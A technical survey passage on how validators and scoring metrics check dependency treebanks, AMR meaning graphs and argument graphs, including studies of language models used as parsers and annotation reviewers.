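Many of the errors were mismatches between a word's class and its relation. The validator could detect them because the two labels came from different sources, so a mistake in one was often inconsistent with the other. If a single annotator or program had chosen both labels, it could have made two mistakes that were consistent with each other, which the validator would have missed.

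A mismatch between a word's class and its relation doesn't show which label is wrong. Yang and colleagues changed the class of "de", but for "up" they kept the class and changed the relation to compound:prt, which UD uses for the particles of phrasal verbs. Changing the class of "up" to ADV would also have satisfied the rule, but it would have left the relation wrong.

The first official release was also missing about 10,000 sentences because of a processing error. The validator tests the sentences in a file and has no record of which ones should be there, so a treebank missing a fifth of its sentences can still pass.

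### The possessives that passed

Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, later trained a parser on the child-language treebank and compared it with Stanza, a widely used parser trained on other English UD treebanks. The new parser was better overall, with 92.5% of words fully correct against Stanza's 85.2%. But in phrases such as "his coffee" and "your dolly", it tended to label the possessive `det`, while standard English UD uses `nmod:poss`. It had learned this error from the treebank, where Padovani and colleagues found it in about 3.5% of possessive pronouns. It is a little surprising that such a small share had a visible effect. Perhaps the errors were concentrated in certain words or in one of the three source projects, but Padovani and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

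The sentence about Sam shows why the validator missed these errors. If "his" is labeled det, its line still has ten columns, det is still one of the 37 relations, and the tree keeps its shape. Level 3 requires a word labeled det to have the class DET or PRON, and "his" is a PRON. It also passes the test for determiners with dependents, because it has none. (The Chinese error with 她的 failed that test only because the phrase is two words, one of which depends on the other.) The label passes level 4 because det has no subtype here, and the lists of auxiliaries at level 5 don't apply.

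UD cannot forbid det on pronouns, because other languages need the combination. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* show that in the treebank for Livvi, a relative of Finnish, all 13 words with the relation det are pronouns. There is also no agreed rule for possessives across languages. Joakim Nivre, one of UD's leading contributors, believes the guidelines imply nmod for any word that refers to a possessor, but Dan Zeman, who maintains the validator, and others read them differently.

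For English the convention is clear, so a project could enforce it with a rule like those for Hebrew. PRP$ is the Penn Treebank's tag for possessive pronouns, and the rule would match every one that has the relation det:

```
pattern { X[xpos="PRP$"]; * -[det]-> X }
```

This would catch the error wherever the tag was right, but someone first had to notice the problem, which in this case took a second parser.

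The comparison exposed another inconsistency. In "grape juice" and "tomato soup", the first noun should have the relation compound, but about 5% of such nouns in the treebank had nmod. Both relations are legal between two nouns, so these trees passed as well. This time, the parser had learned the standard pattern. It often gave the right answer where the reference annotation was wrong, and the scoring program counted each of those answers as an error. The two percentages are not an overall error rate for the treebank, because comparing parsers only draws attention to places where they differ. If both parsers make the same mistake as the annotators, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

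## Dependency trees produced by language models

In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the fork is what she ate with, so the word "fork" depends on "ate". If a parser attaches "fork" to "pizza" instead, the tree wrongly represents the fork as part of the pizza. The tree is still valid, because the same structure is correct for "She ate the pizza with an olive".

The tree rule excludes six in seven of the possible head assignments for the seven words, but it still allows 117,648 wrong trees. Each word can have one of the other six as its head, or 0 if it is the root, so there are 7⁷, or 823,543, ways to assign heads. Most of these are not trees, because they contain a cycle or have the wrong number of roots. According to Cayley's formula, there are nⁿ⁻² ways to join n points into a tree. Any of the n points can be the root, so there are nⁿ⁻¹ rooted trees. For seven words, that is 7⁶, or 117,649,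 of which one is correct.

In a sentence of n words, the rule divides the number of possibilities by n, as would knowing the head of a single word. Each of the six non-root words in a seven-word sentence can also take any of 36 relations, which gives about 256 trillion possible labelled trees.

The rule may catch far fewer than six in seven of language models' errors, because the models don't produce trees at random and many of their mistakes are plausible attachments, such as "fork" attached to "pizza".

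### Attachment scores

The usual measure of a parser's accuracy is the labelled attachment score, or LAS:

LAS = 100 × (words with the right head and the right relation) / (all scored words)

The unlabelled attachment score, UAS, counts a word as right if its head is right, whatever the relation. In the wrong pizza tree, "fork" has the wrong head and the wrong relation (nmod instead of obl), and the other six words are right, so UAS and LAS are both 85.7. If the parser had attached "fork" to "ate" but labelled it an object, UAS would be 100 and LAS would still be 85.7. Every word has the same weight, so a wrong label on "the" lowers LAS as much as the wrong attachment of "fork" does.

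### Stricter rules about shape

A validator could check more than whether the annotation is a tree. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) surveys the constraints that linguists and engineers have proposed. The best known is projectivity, which requires each word and everything below it in the tree to form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. Only 3,876 of the 117,649 possible trees for a seven-word sentence are projective. Both pizza trees are projective, because "with a fork" and "the pizza with a fork" are both unbroken stretches.

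A projectivity check also rejects some correct trees. In "What did she eat the pizza with?", UD attaches "with" to "What", and the rest of the sentence comes between them. Such trees are rare in English but very common in German, and they make up almost 75% of one Ancient Greek treebank that includes poetry. A looser rule requires only that the links can be drawn above the sentence in two colours without any link crossing another of the same colour. About 99.5% of the trees in a range of treebanks satisfy this rule, so it would still raise a false alarm on about one sentence in 200, and it would not catch the misplaced "fork".

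Even the rule that a tree has one root depends on the annotation scheme. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tests parsers on an Arabic treebank in which 545 of the 1,918 test items have more than one root. CamelParser2.0, a parser trained on such data, always produces exactly one root, so it could not get any of those 545 fully correct. When the researchers let the same trained model produce several roots, its LAS rose from 87.5 to 89.3. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that received ten similar annotated sentences with each request, scored 88.2, which is higher than the parser's score with the one-root rule but lower than its score without it.

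### Valid trees and accurate trees

Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, measured validity and accuracy on the same outputs. They tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on all 2,077 test sentences of the English Web Treebank. The models received each sentence as a numbered list of words and had to return JSON with a word class, a head and a relation for every word. There were six prompts:

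- **No examples:** instructions only.
- **Fixed examples:** the same three annotated sentences every time.
- **Similar word classes:** three annotated sentences with a similar pattern of word classes.
- **Similar meaning:** three annotated sentences on a similar subject.
- **Reasoning:** one worked example, and room to reason before answering.
- **Review:** a second request in which the model corrected its answer to the reasoning prompt.

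To find sentences with similar word classes, a program described each sentence by its length, the share of words in each class and the share of each pair of neighbouring classes. It then chose the closest matches of similar length from 12,544 training sentences. "He opened the box with a knife" and "He bought a house with a garden" would both match the pizza sentence perfectly, although "knife" belongs with "opened" and "garden" belongs with "house". The examples can therefore show UD's conventions without showing whether "fork" belongs with the verb or with "pizza".

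The table gives the number of outputs that matched the JSON schema, the number that formed a tree, and LAS:

| Prompt | gpt-oss: valid JSON | gpt-oss: trees | gpt-oss: LAS | Qwen: valid JSON | Qwen: trees | Qwen: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2,077 | 2,017 | 64.7 | 2,071 | 2,017 | 62.9 |
| Fixed examples | 2,077 | 2,035 | 67.3 | 2,076 | 2,044 | 65.3 |
| Similar word classes | 2,077 | 2,005 | 72.4 | 2,076 | 2,054 | 73.2 |
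| Similar meaning | 2,077 | 2,009 | 70.5 | 2,077 | 2,058 | 70.5 |
| Reasoning | 2,077 | 2,044 | 70.0 | 2,074 | 2,013 | 61.7 |
| Review | 2,077 | 2,031 | 70.4 | 2,074 | 2,028 | 63.6 |

For gpt-oss, the most accurate prompt produced the fewest trees, and the second most accurate produced the second fewest. Choosing a prompt by validity rate would have selected the reasoning prompt, which scored 2.4 points of LAS below the most accurate one. Validity was a much better guide for Qwen, where ranking the prompts by validity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that the top two are swapped. With only two models, it's hard to say which pattern is more typical.

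The differences in validity are also small. Across prompts, the number of trees gpt-oss produced varies by only 39, while its LAS varies by almost 8 points. With the most accurate prompt, gpt-oss got about 6,070 of the 21,998 scored words wrong, not counting punctuation, and 72 of its outputs were not trees. Even if those 72 were the longest sentences in the test and every word in them was wrong, about half of the wrong words would still be in valid trees, and the true share is probably much higher.

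Examples with similar word classes seem to have helped mainly with relation labels. Compared with examples of similar meaning, they raised LAS by 1.9 points for gpt-oss and 2.7 for Qwen, but UAS by only 0.8 and 1.3. One of the largest gains was on nmod:poss, the label for possessives such as "his" that caused trouble in the treebank of children's speech. The share of possessives with the right head and label rose from 59.2% to 73.1% for gpt-oss and from 61.2% to 84.2% for Qwen. A tree check ignores labels, so it could not have detected better labels.

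Both models also did badly on forms of "to be" that link a subject to a description. In "Sam is tired", UD makes "tired" the root and attaches "is" to it with the relation cop. Making "is" the root would also give a valid tree. Even with the most accurate prompt, gpt-oss got only 44.3% of these verbs right and Qwen 52.9%.

The review step changed about a tenth of the words. For gpt-oss, it corrected 703 words and introduced errors in 606, and the number of valid trees fell by 13. For Qwen, it corrected 756 and introduced errors in 338. Retries in the Old English study did much better, with about ten corrections for each new error, but there the validator found the mistakes and suggested headwords, while here the model had to find its own mistakes.

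Format may be easier to learn than syntax. In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara (2026) took 24 saved versions of the model OLMo-2 from different stages of its training and gave each a little extra training in parsing. Versions from the first one or two thousand training steps already reproduced over 90% of the words in the required table. Some relations, such as indirect objects and clauses used as subjects, appeared later and remained unstable in many languages.

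### What the tree check left out

In their audit, Afridi and colleagues counted an output as a tree only if its word numbers were exactly right, every head was possible, there was one root, and every word had a path to that root. They did not test whether links crossed, which is reasonable because some correct trees have crossing links. They also did not test whether the word classes and relations were on UD's lists, so an output with an invented relation could pass, although the UD validator would reject it at level 2.

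The audit also did not compare the words in the output with the words in the sentence, and the scoring program matched words by number. A model could therefore have copied "fork" as "spoon" without failing the audit or losing points. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) reports that language models often add words that are not in the sentence when they draw phrase-structure trees. Adel and colleagues found the same fault when models had to split Arabic text into words themselves. In a sample of 500 sentences, 128 of Gemini 3 Flash's 228 errors in this step were invented items, including English words such as "village". A program can catch these errors by comparing the output with the input.

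### Older parsers and newer models

Afridi and colleagues also ran the Stanza parser on the same test. Its LAS was 88.0, about 15 points higher than either language model scored with its best prompt. Neither model is close to the frontier of late 2026, since Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and gpt-oss from 2025. The researchers also turned off gpt-oss's built-in reasoning. The gap is therefore not a good estimate of how current models would compare with Stanza.

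Somewhat newer models came closer to the trained parser in Arabic. Without examples, GPT-5.2 had a LAS of 72.8 and Gemini 3 Flash 78.3. With ten similar sentences in the prompt, they reached 85.0 and 88.2, while the better version of the trained parser reached 89.3. But the researchers drew those examples from about two thirds of the treebank's training sentences, so the method needs nearly as much human annotation as a trained parser.

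The gap was wider in *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), a collection of treebanks for nine African languages. With five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average LAS of 59.2 and GPT-5.2 had 52.5, while Stanza had 77.5. The treebanks use a variant of UD in which words such as auxiliaries and prepositions are heads. Without examples, Gemini found the right head for 65% of the words in the treebanks' special relation for possessives, but it never used the right label. It used broader labels instead, such as the one for modifiers, and those labels would pass a list check.

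### A Greek treebank annotated by a model

So far, the reference annotations have come from people. In *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text*, Mikros and Fitsilis (2026) used a language model to create the reference. Katharevousa, a formal variety of Greek with many archaic features, was the language of the Greek state until a reform in 1976. The texts are written questions that members of parliament submitted in 1976 and 1977. A program had converted them from page images to text.

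Mikros and Fitsilis had a language model annotate sentences in batches and required it to follow a schema. Scripts recovered nearly valid JSON, retried failed sentences, and kept those that passed the automatic checks. The resulting set has 1,697 sentences, 132 of them from retries. No expert has reviewed the whole set, although a review of a sample was in progress when they published it. Buzaaba and colleagues also ran automatic checks for missing labels, extra roots and cycles, but only after native speakers had annotated the sentences and agreed on a final tree for each.

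Mikros and Fitsilis set aside 340 sentences as a test and used the other 1,357 to train parsers. They also tested existing parsers for modern and ancient Greek:

| Parser | Trained on this corpus? | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza, Ancient Greek | No | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| Stanza, modern Greek | No | 60.8 | 34.0 |
| spaCy, modern Greek | No | 54.9 | 41.8 |
| mBERT | Yes | 58.9 | 45.4 |
| Stanza | Yes | 57.6 | 49.4 |
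| Logistic model with hand-designed features | Yes | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| XLM-R | Yes | 61.0 | 51.6 |

These scores measure how closely each parser reproduces the language model's annotations. If those annotations are right for 85% of the test words, a perfect parser would score 85, while a parser that made exactly the model's mistakes would score 100. Parsers trained on the corpus have an advantage because the same model annotated both their training sentences and the test sentences.

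XLM-R and the existing Stanza parser for modern Greek found almost the same share of heads, but XLM-R's LAS was 17.7 points higher, so nearly all of its advantage was in the labels. Mikros and Fitsilis attribute the low scores of existing parsers to the differences between Katharevousa and other kinds of Greek. That is plausible, but the language model may also have used some labels differently from the people who annotated the other Greek treebanks. XLM-R would have learned that usage whether or not it was correct. An expert would have to examine the labels to tell the two explanations apart.

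It is also unclear why even the best LAS was only 51.6. The parsers may have had too little data, or the model may have analysed the same construction in different ways, which would make its annotations hard to predict. In *AfriSUD*, Stanza reached a LAS of 77.1 on isiXhosa after training on roughly 325 human-annotated sentences, so inconsistent annotation is a reasonable suspicion. However, the languages and texts are very different, and Mikros and Fitsilis trained their version of Stanza only briefly.

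Researchers can still use the scores to compare parsers under the same conditions, and can repeat the experiment, because the sentences and the split are fixed and public. Mikros and Fitsilis acknowledge that the lack of full expert review limits what they can claim about linguistic correctness.

The automatic checks also missed some faults that they could have caught. When Mikros and Fitsilis trained Stanza, it found structural inconsistencies in parts of the data because it enforces UD's tree rules more strictly than their evaluation scripts do. They do not report how many sentences had these faults. A scoring script can miss them because LAS counts each word separately and can be calculated even if the links form a cycle. Padovani and colleagues had a related problem when one of their parsers for children's speech did not reliably produce trees that Stanza's scoring script could process,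 so they scored it with the parser's own software. Running the official UD validator before training would have been a simple way to find such faults in the Greek data.

### How much a model-made reference can raise a score

Kellert, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Switch*, scored GPT-4.1's trees against two kinds of reference. The sentences mixed Spanish with English or with Guaraní, a language of Paraguay and neighbouring countries. For one reference, experts annotated a small sample from nothing. For the other, bilingual annotators corrected the model's own trees:

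| Sentences | LAS against independent annotation | LAS against corrected model output |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English | 76.3 | 95.3 |
| Spanish–Guaraní | 59.9 | 77.4 |

The difference has at least two causes. Annotators who start from a draft may leave its mistakes in place, and these annotators had instructions to accept any plausible analysis. The scoring was also more lenient, because it treated some groups of relations as equivalent. One group contained root, aux and cop, so confusing the label for "is" with the label for the root of the sentence did not count as an error. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the draft from that of the lenient rules. In the Greek corpus, no human had corrected most of the sentences, so the reference could be even closer to what the model tends to produce.

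Some analyses that follow Kellert and colleagues' instructions would also fail a tree check. For the interrupted sentence "It's the end of the...", their scheme leaves "of" and the second "the" without heads because the noun they belong to is missing.

### When annotators prefer the model's tree

Reference annotations made by people can also be wrong. *THIVLVC* (Pommeret, Wagret and Deret, 2026) describes a Latin parsing system in which Gemini 3 Flash revises the output of an older parser, UDPipe, using UD's guidelines and five similar sentences from a Latin treebank. The system raised LAS from 57.2 to 72.9 on poetry by Seneca, but only from 82.2 to 83.3 on prose by Thomas Aquinas, where UDPipe was already fairly accurate.

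The researchers then took 300 cases in which the system disagreed with the reference. Two annotators saw both analyses without knowing which was which, and could choose one, reject both, or call the case undecidable. They chose the same analysis in 167 cases, the system's in 89 and the reference in 78. The usual scoring would count all 167 as errors by the system.

The 89 to 78 split is close enough to even that chance could explain it, so it isn't evidence that the system is more accurate than the reference. The annotators also disagreed often. When both picked a side, they agreed 74.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The comparison also missed any mistakes the system and the reference shared.

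The reference contained some clear mistakes. In *ut ex dictis patet* ("as is clear from what has been said"), it labelled the preposition *ex* as mark, which UD uses for words that introduce a clause. In another sentence, it gave *ex* the correct label, case. The system used case both times. The reference also labelled the complement of the verb *pertinere* ("to concern") inconsistently, as obl:arg in one sentence and plain obl in another, although UD allows both labels.

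The system also made real mistakes. One of the most common was labelling participles as ordinary adjectives, although the guidelines in the prompt explained the difference. In seven cases, it added a subtype for place to an adverb where the reference had none. The treebank that supplied its examples uses that subtype for *unde* ("from where" or "hence"), but the test treebank does not. Both conventions are defensible, and the system lost points for following the one in its examples.

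Sometimes the text itself allows two analyses. *Hic rapax torrens cadit* can mean "this violent torrent falls" or "here a violent torrent falls". *Hic* depends on the noun in the first reading and on the verb in the second, but a treebank records only one analysis.

Human annotators disagree about trees in other languages too. Buzaaba and colleagues compared pairs of annotators in four of the African languages they studied, before the teams settled their differences. LAS agreement ranged from 94.7 in Runyankore to 76.0 in Kinyarwanda. If a parser differs from the final Kinyarwanda reference on a fifth of the words, some of those differences may therefore match one annotator's original choices.

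An answer can also make linguistic sense and still be incorrect under the guidelines. In one of Adel and colleagues' examples, the Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in meaning. Gemini 3 Flash often gave the gender and number that fit the meaning of such words, but the annotation scheme requires those that fit the form, so the reference was right.

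## Meaning graphs: Abstract Meaning Representation

In "The teacher asked the student to leave", the student is both the person the teacher asked and the person who should leave. A dependency tree gives "student" only one head, so it can't show both. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which Banarescu and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents each sentence as a graph, where one item can have several incoming links. Programs can check that a graph follows AMR's notation, uses only permitted links and gives each verb only the roles it takes, but a graph that passes all these checks can still wrongly show the teacher as the person who should leave.

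### How a sentence becomes a graph

AMR graphs usually take the form of bracketed text. This is a slightly simplified graph for the example:

```
(a / ask-02
   :ARG0 (t / teacher)
   :ARG2 (s / student)
   :ARG1 (l / leave-11
            :ARG0 s))
```

Each pair of brackets encloses a node, written as a variable (`a`), a slash and a concept (`ask-02`). A concept can be an English word, a special keyword or a numbered verb sense from PropBank, a dictionary of verbs and their roles. Labels that begin with a colon are roles, and here each one links two nodes. The meaning of a numbered role depends on the verb. For `ask-02`, `:ARG0` is the person asking, `:ARG2` is the person asked and `:ARG1` is the requested action. For `leave-11`, `:ARG0` is the person who leaves.

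Nested brackets can only describe a tree, according to the documentation of Penman, a Python library for this notation. The last line therefore uses the variable `s` to point back to the student. In a drawing of the graph, three arrows would run from `ask-02` to the teacher, the student and `leave-11`, and a fourth would run from `leave-11` to the student.

AMR ignores much of a sentence's wording. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) repeats an example in which "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "The man's description of the mission: disaster" have the same graph. AMR also doesn't record which words each node comes from, so a validator can't check the graph against the sentence word by word, the way it can with a dependency tree.

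### What a parser library detects

Penman decodes the text into a graph and encodes the graph back into text. Decoding fails if a closing bracket is missing. According to Penman's *Notes on Serialization*, the library also rejects a node that has no variable or has two concepts. But it accepts some odd graphs, including an empty pair of brackets and a role with nothing after it, as well as cycles, which the usual definition of AMR excludes.

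An optional check compares each role with AMR's list of roles. In an example from Penman's manual, a graph for "I swim backstroke" has the role `:stroke`, and the check reports "invalid role". This is the only test the option adds for graphs already in bracketed text, and it doesn't look up which roles a verb takes.

Errors in variables are harder to catch. If a graph defines the same variable twice, as in `(a / alpha :ARG0 (b / beta) :ARG1 (b / beta))`, Penman issues a warning but still decodes the graph. In the GitHub bug report *incorrect PENMAN encoding oof triple list with duplicate :instance triple*, a user found that re-encoding such a graph produced faulty text, and the developer agreed that the library's methods for detecting the problem were insufficient.

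A variable can also refer to nothing. Suppose a model leaves out the line that introduces the student but keeps `:ARG0 s` at the end. Penman treats a symbol that never heads a node as a constant, like a number, as its developer explains in another discussion (goodmami, 2024). The graph would still decode, but with the constant `s` in place of the student as the one who leaves.

### Rules about verbs and names

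More detailed checks have existed since AMR's first year. *About the AMR Checker* (Hermjakob, 2013) describes a program that looks for likely mistakes in annotators' graphs, such as an `:ARG0` on a verb sense that has only `:ARG1` and `:ARG2`. The program would also flag the simplified graph above, because AMR represents a teacher as a person who teaches.

Hermjakob's main example is a graph for "Roosevelt announced his decision to run for reelection" with five faults. The name is misspelled and has the wrong structure, `run-02` has two `:ARG1` roles, "reelection" should be a verb sense, and the link that makes Roosevelt the person who decided is missing. A program can find the doubled role and the malformed name from the graph alone, but it also needs the sentence to detect the misspelling or the missing link expressed by "his".

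Many of the checker's false alarms come from comparing the graph with the sentence. The checker suggests `die-01` for "dead", which is right for "a dead cockroach" but wrong for "dead wrong". It may also flag a correct use of `imprison-01` for "behind bars". Hermjakob therefore leaves every decision to the annotator.

The dictionary of verb senses also has gaps. In a GitHub discussion about adding such rules to Penman, a developer considers it easy to flag an `:ARG3` on a concept that doesn't have one, but notes that a new word such as "wug" could be a verb that takes any number of roles. The developer suggests that scoring how plausible a graph is might sometimes work better than labeling it valid or invalid.

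Changing the last `s` in the example to `t` means that the teacher leaves instead of the student. The brackets still balance, `:ARG0` is still on the list, `leave-11` still takes an `:ARG0`, and a teacher can fill that role as well as a student can. Both versions decode without error, and none of the rules described above distinguishes them.

A project could add a rule that the person asked must be the one who performs the requested action. This would catch the error, but it would raise a false alarm on "The teacher asked the student to be seen by a nurse", where the nurse does the seeing. "Promise" would need the opposite rule, because in "The teacher promised the student to leave" the teacher leaves. Such rules could provide useful warnings, but someone would have to write them for each verb.

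### How scores count the wrong person leaving

Smatch, the standard score for AMR, splits each graph into triples, one for each node's concept and one for each link. Two graphs may use different variables, so Smatch searches for the pairing of nodes that produces the most matching triples, then calculates F1. The correct graph above has eight triples: four concepts and four links. The version in which the teacher leaves matches seven of them, so its F1 is 7/8, or 0.875. (Software that also counts the root as a triple gives 0.889.)

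Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, use 0.83 as the level of agreement between human annotators. The graph that is wrong about who should leave scores higher than that. In a longer sentence with 40 triples, the same mistake would leave a score of 0.975.

SemBLEU, another score, also counts chains of links. In the example, all four concepts and three of the four links match, but the only two-link chain, from `ask-02` through `leave-11` to the student, does not. SemBLEU combines the shares of concepts, links and chains that match, so the wrong link lowers the score more than once. Yuen and colleagues use this example to argue that SemBLEU is better at detecting errors of meaning.

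Smatch can also be too generous because it uses the pairing that gives the highest score. *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (Zeman and Gamba, 2026) shows this with two invented graphs for "You are the manager of the business". Each graph has two nodes for people, and Smatch pairs "you" in one graph with the speaker in the other. Zeman and Gamba instead pair nodes by the words they come from, which works for Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), an extension of AMR to many languages, because UMR records those words. In one document, their method left 203 nodes unpaired, and one of the two researchers judged that 82% of them had no partner among the other unpaired nodes.

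A harmless difference can lower a Smatch score about as much as a serious one. In *SETUP*, Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein (2025) trained parsers to produce UMR graphs. For "oops sorry, I meant behind :)", one parser's graph matched the reference except for an extra node for the smiley, which is in the sentence. The graph's Smatch score was 91.9 out of 100.

### Validity and accuracy in deeper graphs

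Ho trained four small open models to produce AMR and compared their structural errors with their Smatch F1. The training set had 55,635 sentences with human-made graphs. Ho then grouped test graphs by depth, the number of links between the root and the furthest node. (The teacher graph has a depth of 2.) The first test had 30 human-made graphs at each depth from 1 to 10. The second had 500 at each depth from 2 to 12, but other parsers had made those reference graphs. The table gives averages across depths:

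| Model | F1, human reference | Structural errors per 30 graphs | F1, parser-made reference | Structural errors per 500 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.87 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-Distilled (8B) | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 7.3 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 0.79 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 32.6 |

Phi-3.5 had the fewest structural errors in both tests, and its graphs stayed valid most consistently as depth increased. But in the first test, its F1 fell from 0.838 to 0.767 beyond depth four. LLaMA-3.2 had the best average F1, and its structural errors appeared only beyond depth eight.

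The contrast is greater in the second test. At depth 12, 466 of Phi-3.5's 500 graphs were valid, compared with 382 for LLaMA-3.2 and 320 for Gemma-2. Yet all four models had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.75 at depths 11 and 12. Someone choosing a model by validity would have strongly preferred Phi-3.5 to Gemma-2, although their F1 scores were nearly the same.

Those scores probably cover only the valid graphs. If Ho had scored Gemma-2's 180 invalid graphs as zero, the model's average at depth 12 could not have exceeded 0.64. Phi-3.5 may therefore have lost points on difficult sentences for which Gemma-2 produced no usable graph. This difference doesn't explain why Phi-3.5's score fell beyond depth four in the first test, because LLaMA-3.2 also produced valid graphs at the next few depths and had a higher average F1.

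Ho suggests that models trade off valid structure against accurate meaning, and that the way Phi-3.5 learned to follow instructions favours structure. The four models differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test this. In *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues trained a Llama model that had higher Smatch scores after reinforcement learning and also consistently obeyed AMR's low-level constraints, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

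Ho's exact figures also warrant some caution. Thirty graphs per depth is a small sample, and the F1 scores for individual text types in the human-made test set are only 0.30 to 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with the score of about 0.8 for the whole set. All four models are also small and dated, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models.

Larger models that received only a prompt had similar problems a few years ago. In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (2023), Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues found that models reliably reproduced AMR's basic format, but almost none of their graphs were fully accurate, even when the prompt included examples. In *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (2025), Li and Fowlie got a Smatch score of at most 60 out of 100 from GPT-4o, which is also an old model now.

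### A separate search for errors of meaning

Yuen and colleagues used GPT-4o to correct another parser's graphs instead of drawing new ones. The parser, AMRBart, dates from 2022 and can also turn a graph back into a sentence. Their system works as follows:

1. AMRBart draws a graph of the original sentence, then writes a new sentence from the graph.
2. GPT-4o compares the two sentences for differences in meaning, such as who did what, what a "not" applies to or which quantities appear.
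3. It traces each difference to a part of the graph and makes at most two repairs, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.70.
4. A program decodes the repaired graph with Penman and encodes it again. If this fails, GPT-4o receives the graph and the error message and tries to fix the format. After three failed attempts, the system marks the graph as invalid.

The program in step 4 would accept a graph in which the teacher leaves, so only steps 2 and 3 could correct that error. In those steps, AMRBart might turn the wrong graph into a sentence like "The teacher asked the student for permission to leave", which GPT-4o could recognise as different from the original. But AMRBart might also write the original sentence from the wrong graph, because that is the more usual thing to say. The sentences would then match, and GPT-4o would have to notice the error in the graph itself.

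The main test was GrAPES, a set of sentences that are hard for AMR parsers, with long lists, nested clauses and ambiguous pronouns. The best version of the system also gave GPT-4o grammatical analyses from other programs. This version changed 456 of 1,471 graphs (31%) and raised SemBLEU from 0.671 to 0.706 and Smatch from 0.800 to 0.822. The most common repairs (23%) were to a verb's main roles, as in the teacher example. On a standard test set with more everyday text, it changed only 6% of graphs, and SemBLEU rose from 0.721 to 0.728.

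The larger rise in SemBLEU fits the argument that Smatch understates such repairs. But SemBLEU would also change more over a harmless difference near the top of a graph, such as one between two similar verb senses, because a node there belongs to many chains. The larger change therefore does not by itself show that SemBLEU measures meaning better.

The choice of parser mattered more than the repairs. SPRING, an older parser, had a SemBLEU of 0.738 on GrAPES before any repair, higher than AMRBart's score after repair. Repairs raised SPRING's score to 0.753.

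Yuen and colleagues also evaluated one run by hand and report 91% accuracy in a footnote, but they don't explain how many graphs they read or what they counted as accurate. If the figure refers to the 456 changed graphs, about 41 of the repairs were wrong, and some of those may have spoiled correct annotations, as with the retries for Old English lemmas. The figure also wouldn't include errors that GPT-4o left in place.

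Newer models did not help here. GPT-5.2 and o3 tended to make unnecessary repairs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini often missed necessary ones. The prompt may be partly why, since Yuen and colleagues note that it has to be adapted to each model.

### What a script can recover from missing brackets

In one of their UMR parsers, Markle and colleagues convert a dependency tree into a partial graph, then use the language model T5 to complete it. T5 sometimes omitted or added brackets, and in long graphs it often left out the last one. Markle and colleagues wrote a script that finds and corrects these mismatches, but they don't report how many graphs it changed or how it determines where a bracket belongs.

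The script can easily restore brackets missing from the end by counting the opening and closing brackets and adding the difference. If the rest of the text is complete, this gives exactly the graph the model was writing.

A bracket missing from the middle is more difficult. Here is a graph for "Yesterday the teacher asked the student to leave":

```
(a / ask-02
   :ARG0 (t / teacher)
   :ARG2 (s / student)
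   :ARG1 (l / leave-11
            :ARG0 s)
   :time (y / yesterday))
```

Suppose the model omits the bracket after `:ARG0 s`. The count is one short, as before, but adding a bracket at the end puts `:time` inside `leave-11`, so "yesterday" now gives the time of the leaving instead of the asking. The graph is valid, and a rule about verbs wouldn't catch the error, since "to leave tomorrow" would have the same structure. If the model has kept the indentation, a script could use it to place the bracket correctly. Otherwise, the script needs information from the sentence.

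A language model that repairs the brackets can face the same difficulty. When the system of Yuen and colleagues requests a format fix, it sends the graph and the error message but not the sentence. GPT-4o could guess from general knowledge that people don't ask others to leave yesterday, but for "on Monday" both places would be plausible.

A script that adds closing brackets cannot restore missing content. If the output stops after `(s / student`, adding two closing brackets produces a valid graph in which the teacher asks the student, but the leaving event is missing. A project could treat outputs that reached the length limit separately, since they are the most likely to have lost content.

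A graph with balanced brackets can also have reversed roles. For the sentence "Yes, even flowers have thorns", the T5 parser chose the right verb sense, `have-03`, but made the thorn `:ARG0`, the owner, and the flower `:ARG1`, the thing owned, so the graph means that thorns have flowers. Markle and colleagues describe the thorn's role as correct, although their own reference graph has the roles the other way round.

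## Argument graphs: an exact validator against a model reviewer

An argument graph shows how the statements in a text support or attack each other. Language models can produce these graphs, and projects usually have another model review them. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared a model reviewer with a rule-based validator. The reviewer found nearly all the errors they had planted, but it also wrongly flagged about one in ten correct graphs.

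### Statements, support and exceptions

The graphs came from a corpus of 112 short texts, most of which answer questions such as whether shopping malls should open on Sundays. One of the texts that Peldszus and Stede (2016) print in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts* is about energy-saving light bulbs. A simplified graph for it could look like this:

```
s1  Energy-saving bulbs contain toxins.
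s2  One bulb can contain five milligrams of mercury.
s3  Shops should stop selling the bulbs.  (main claim)
s4  The bulbs are unbreakable.
s5  The bulbs can break.
```

a1  s2 supports s1
a2  s1 supports s3, unless s4
a3  s5 attacks s4
```

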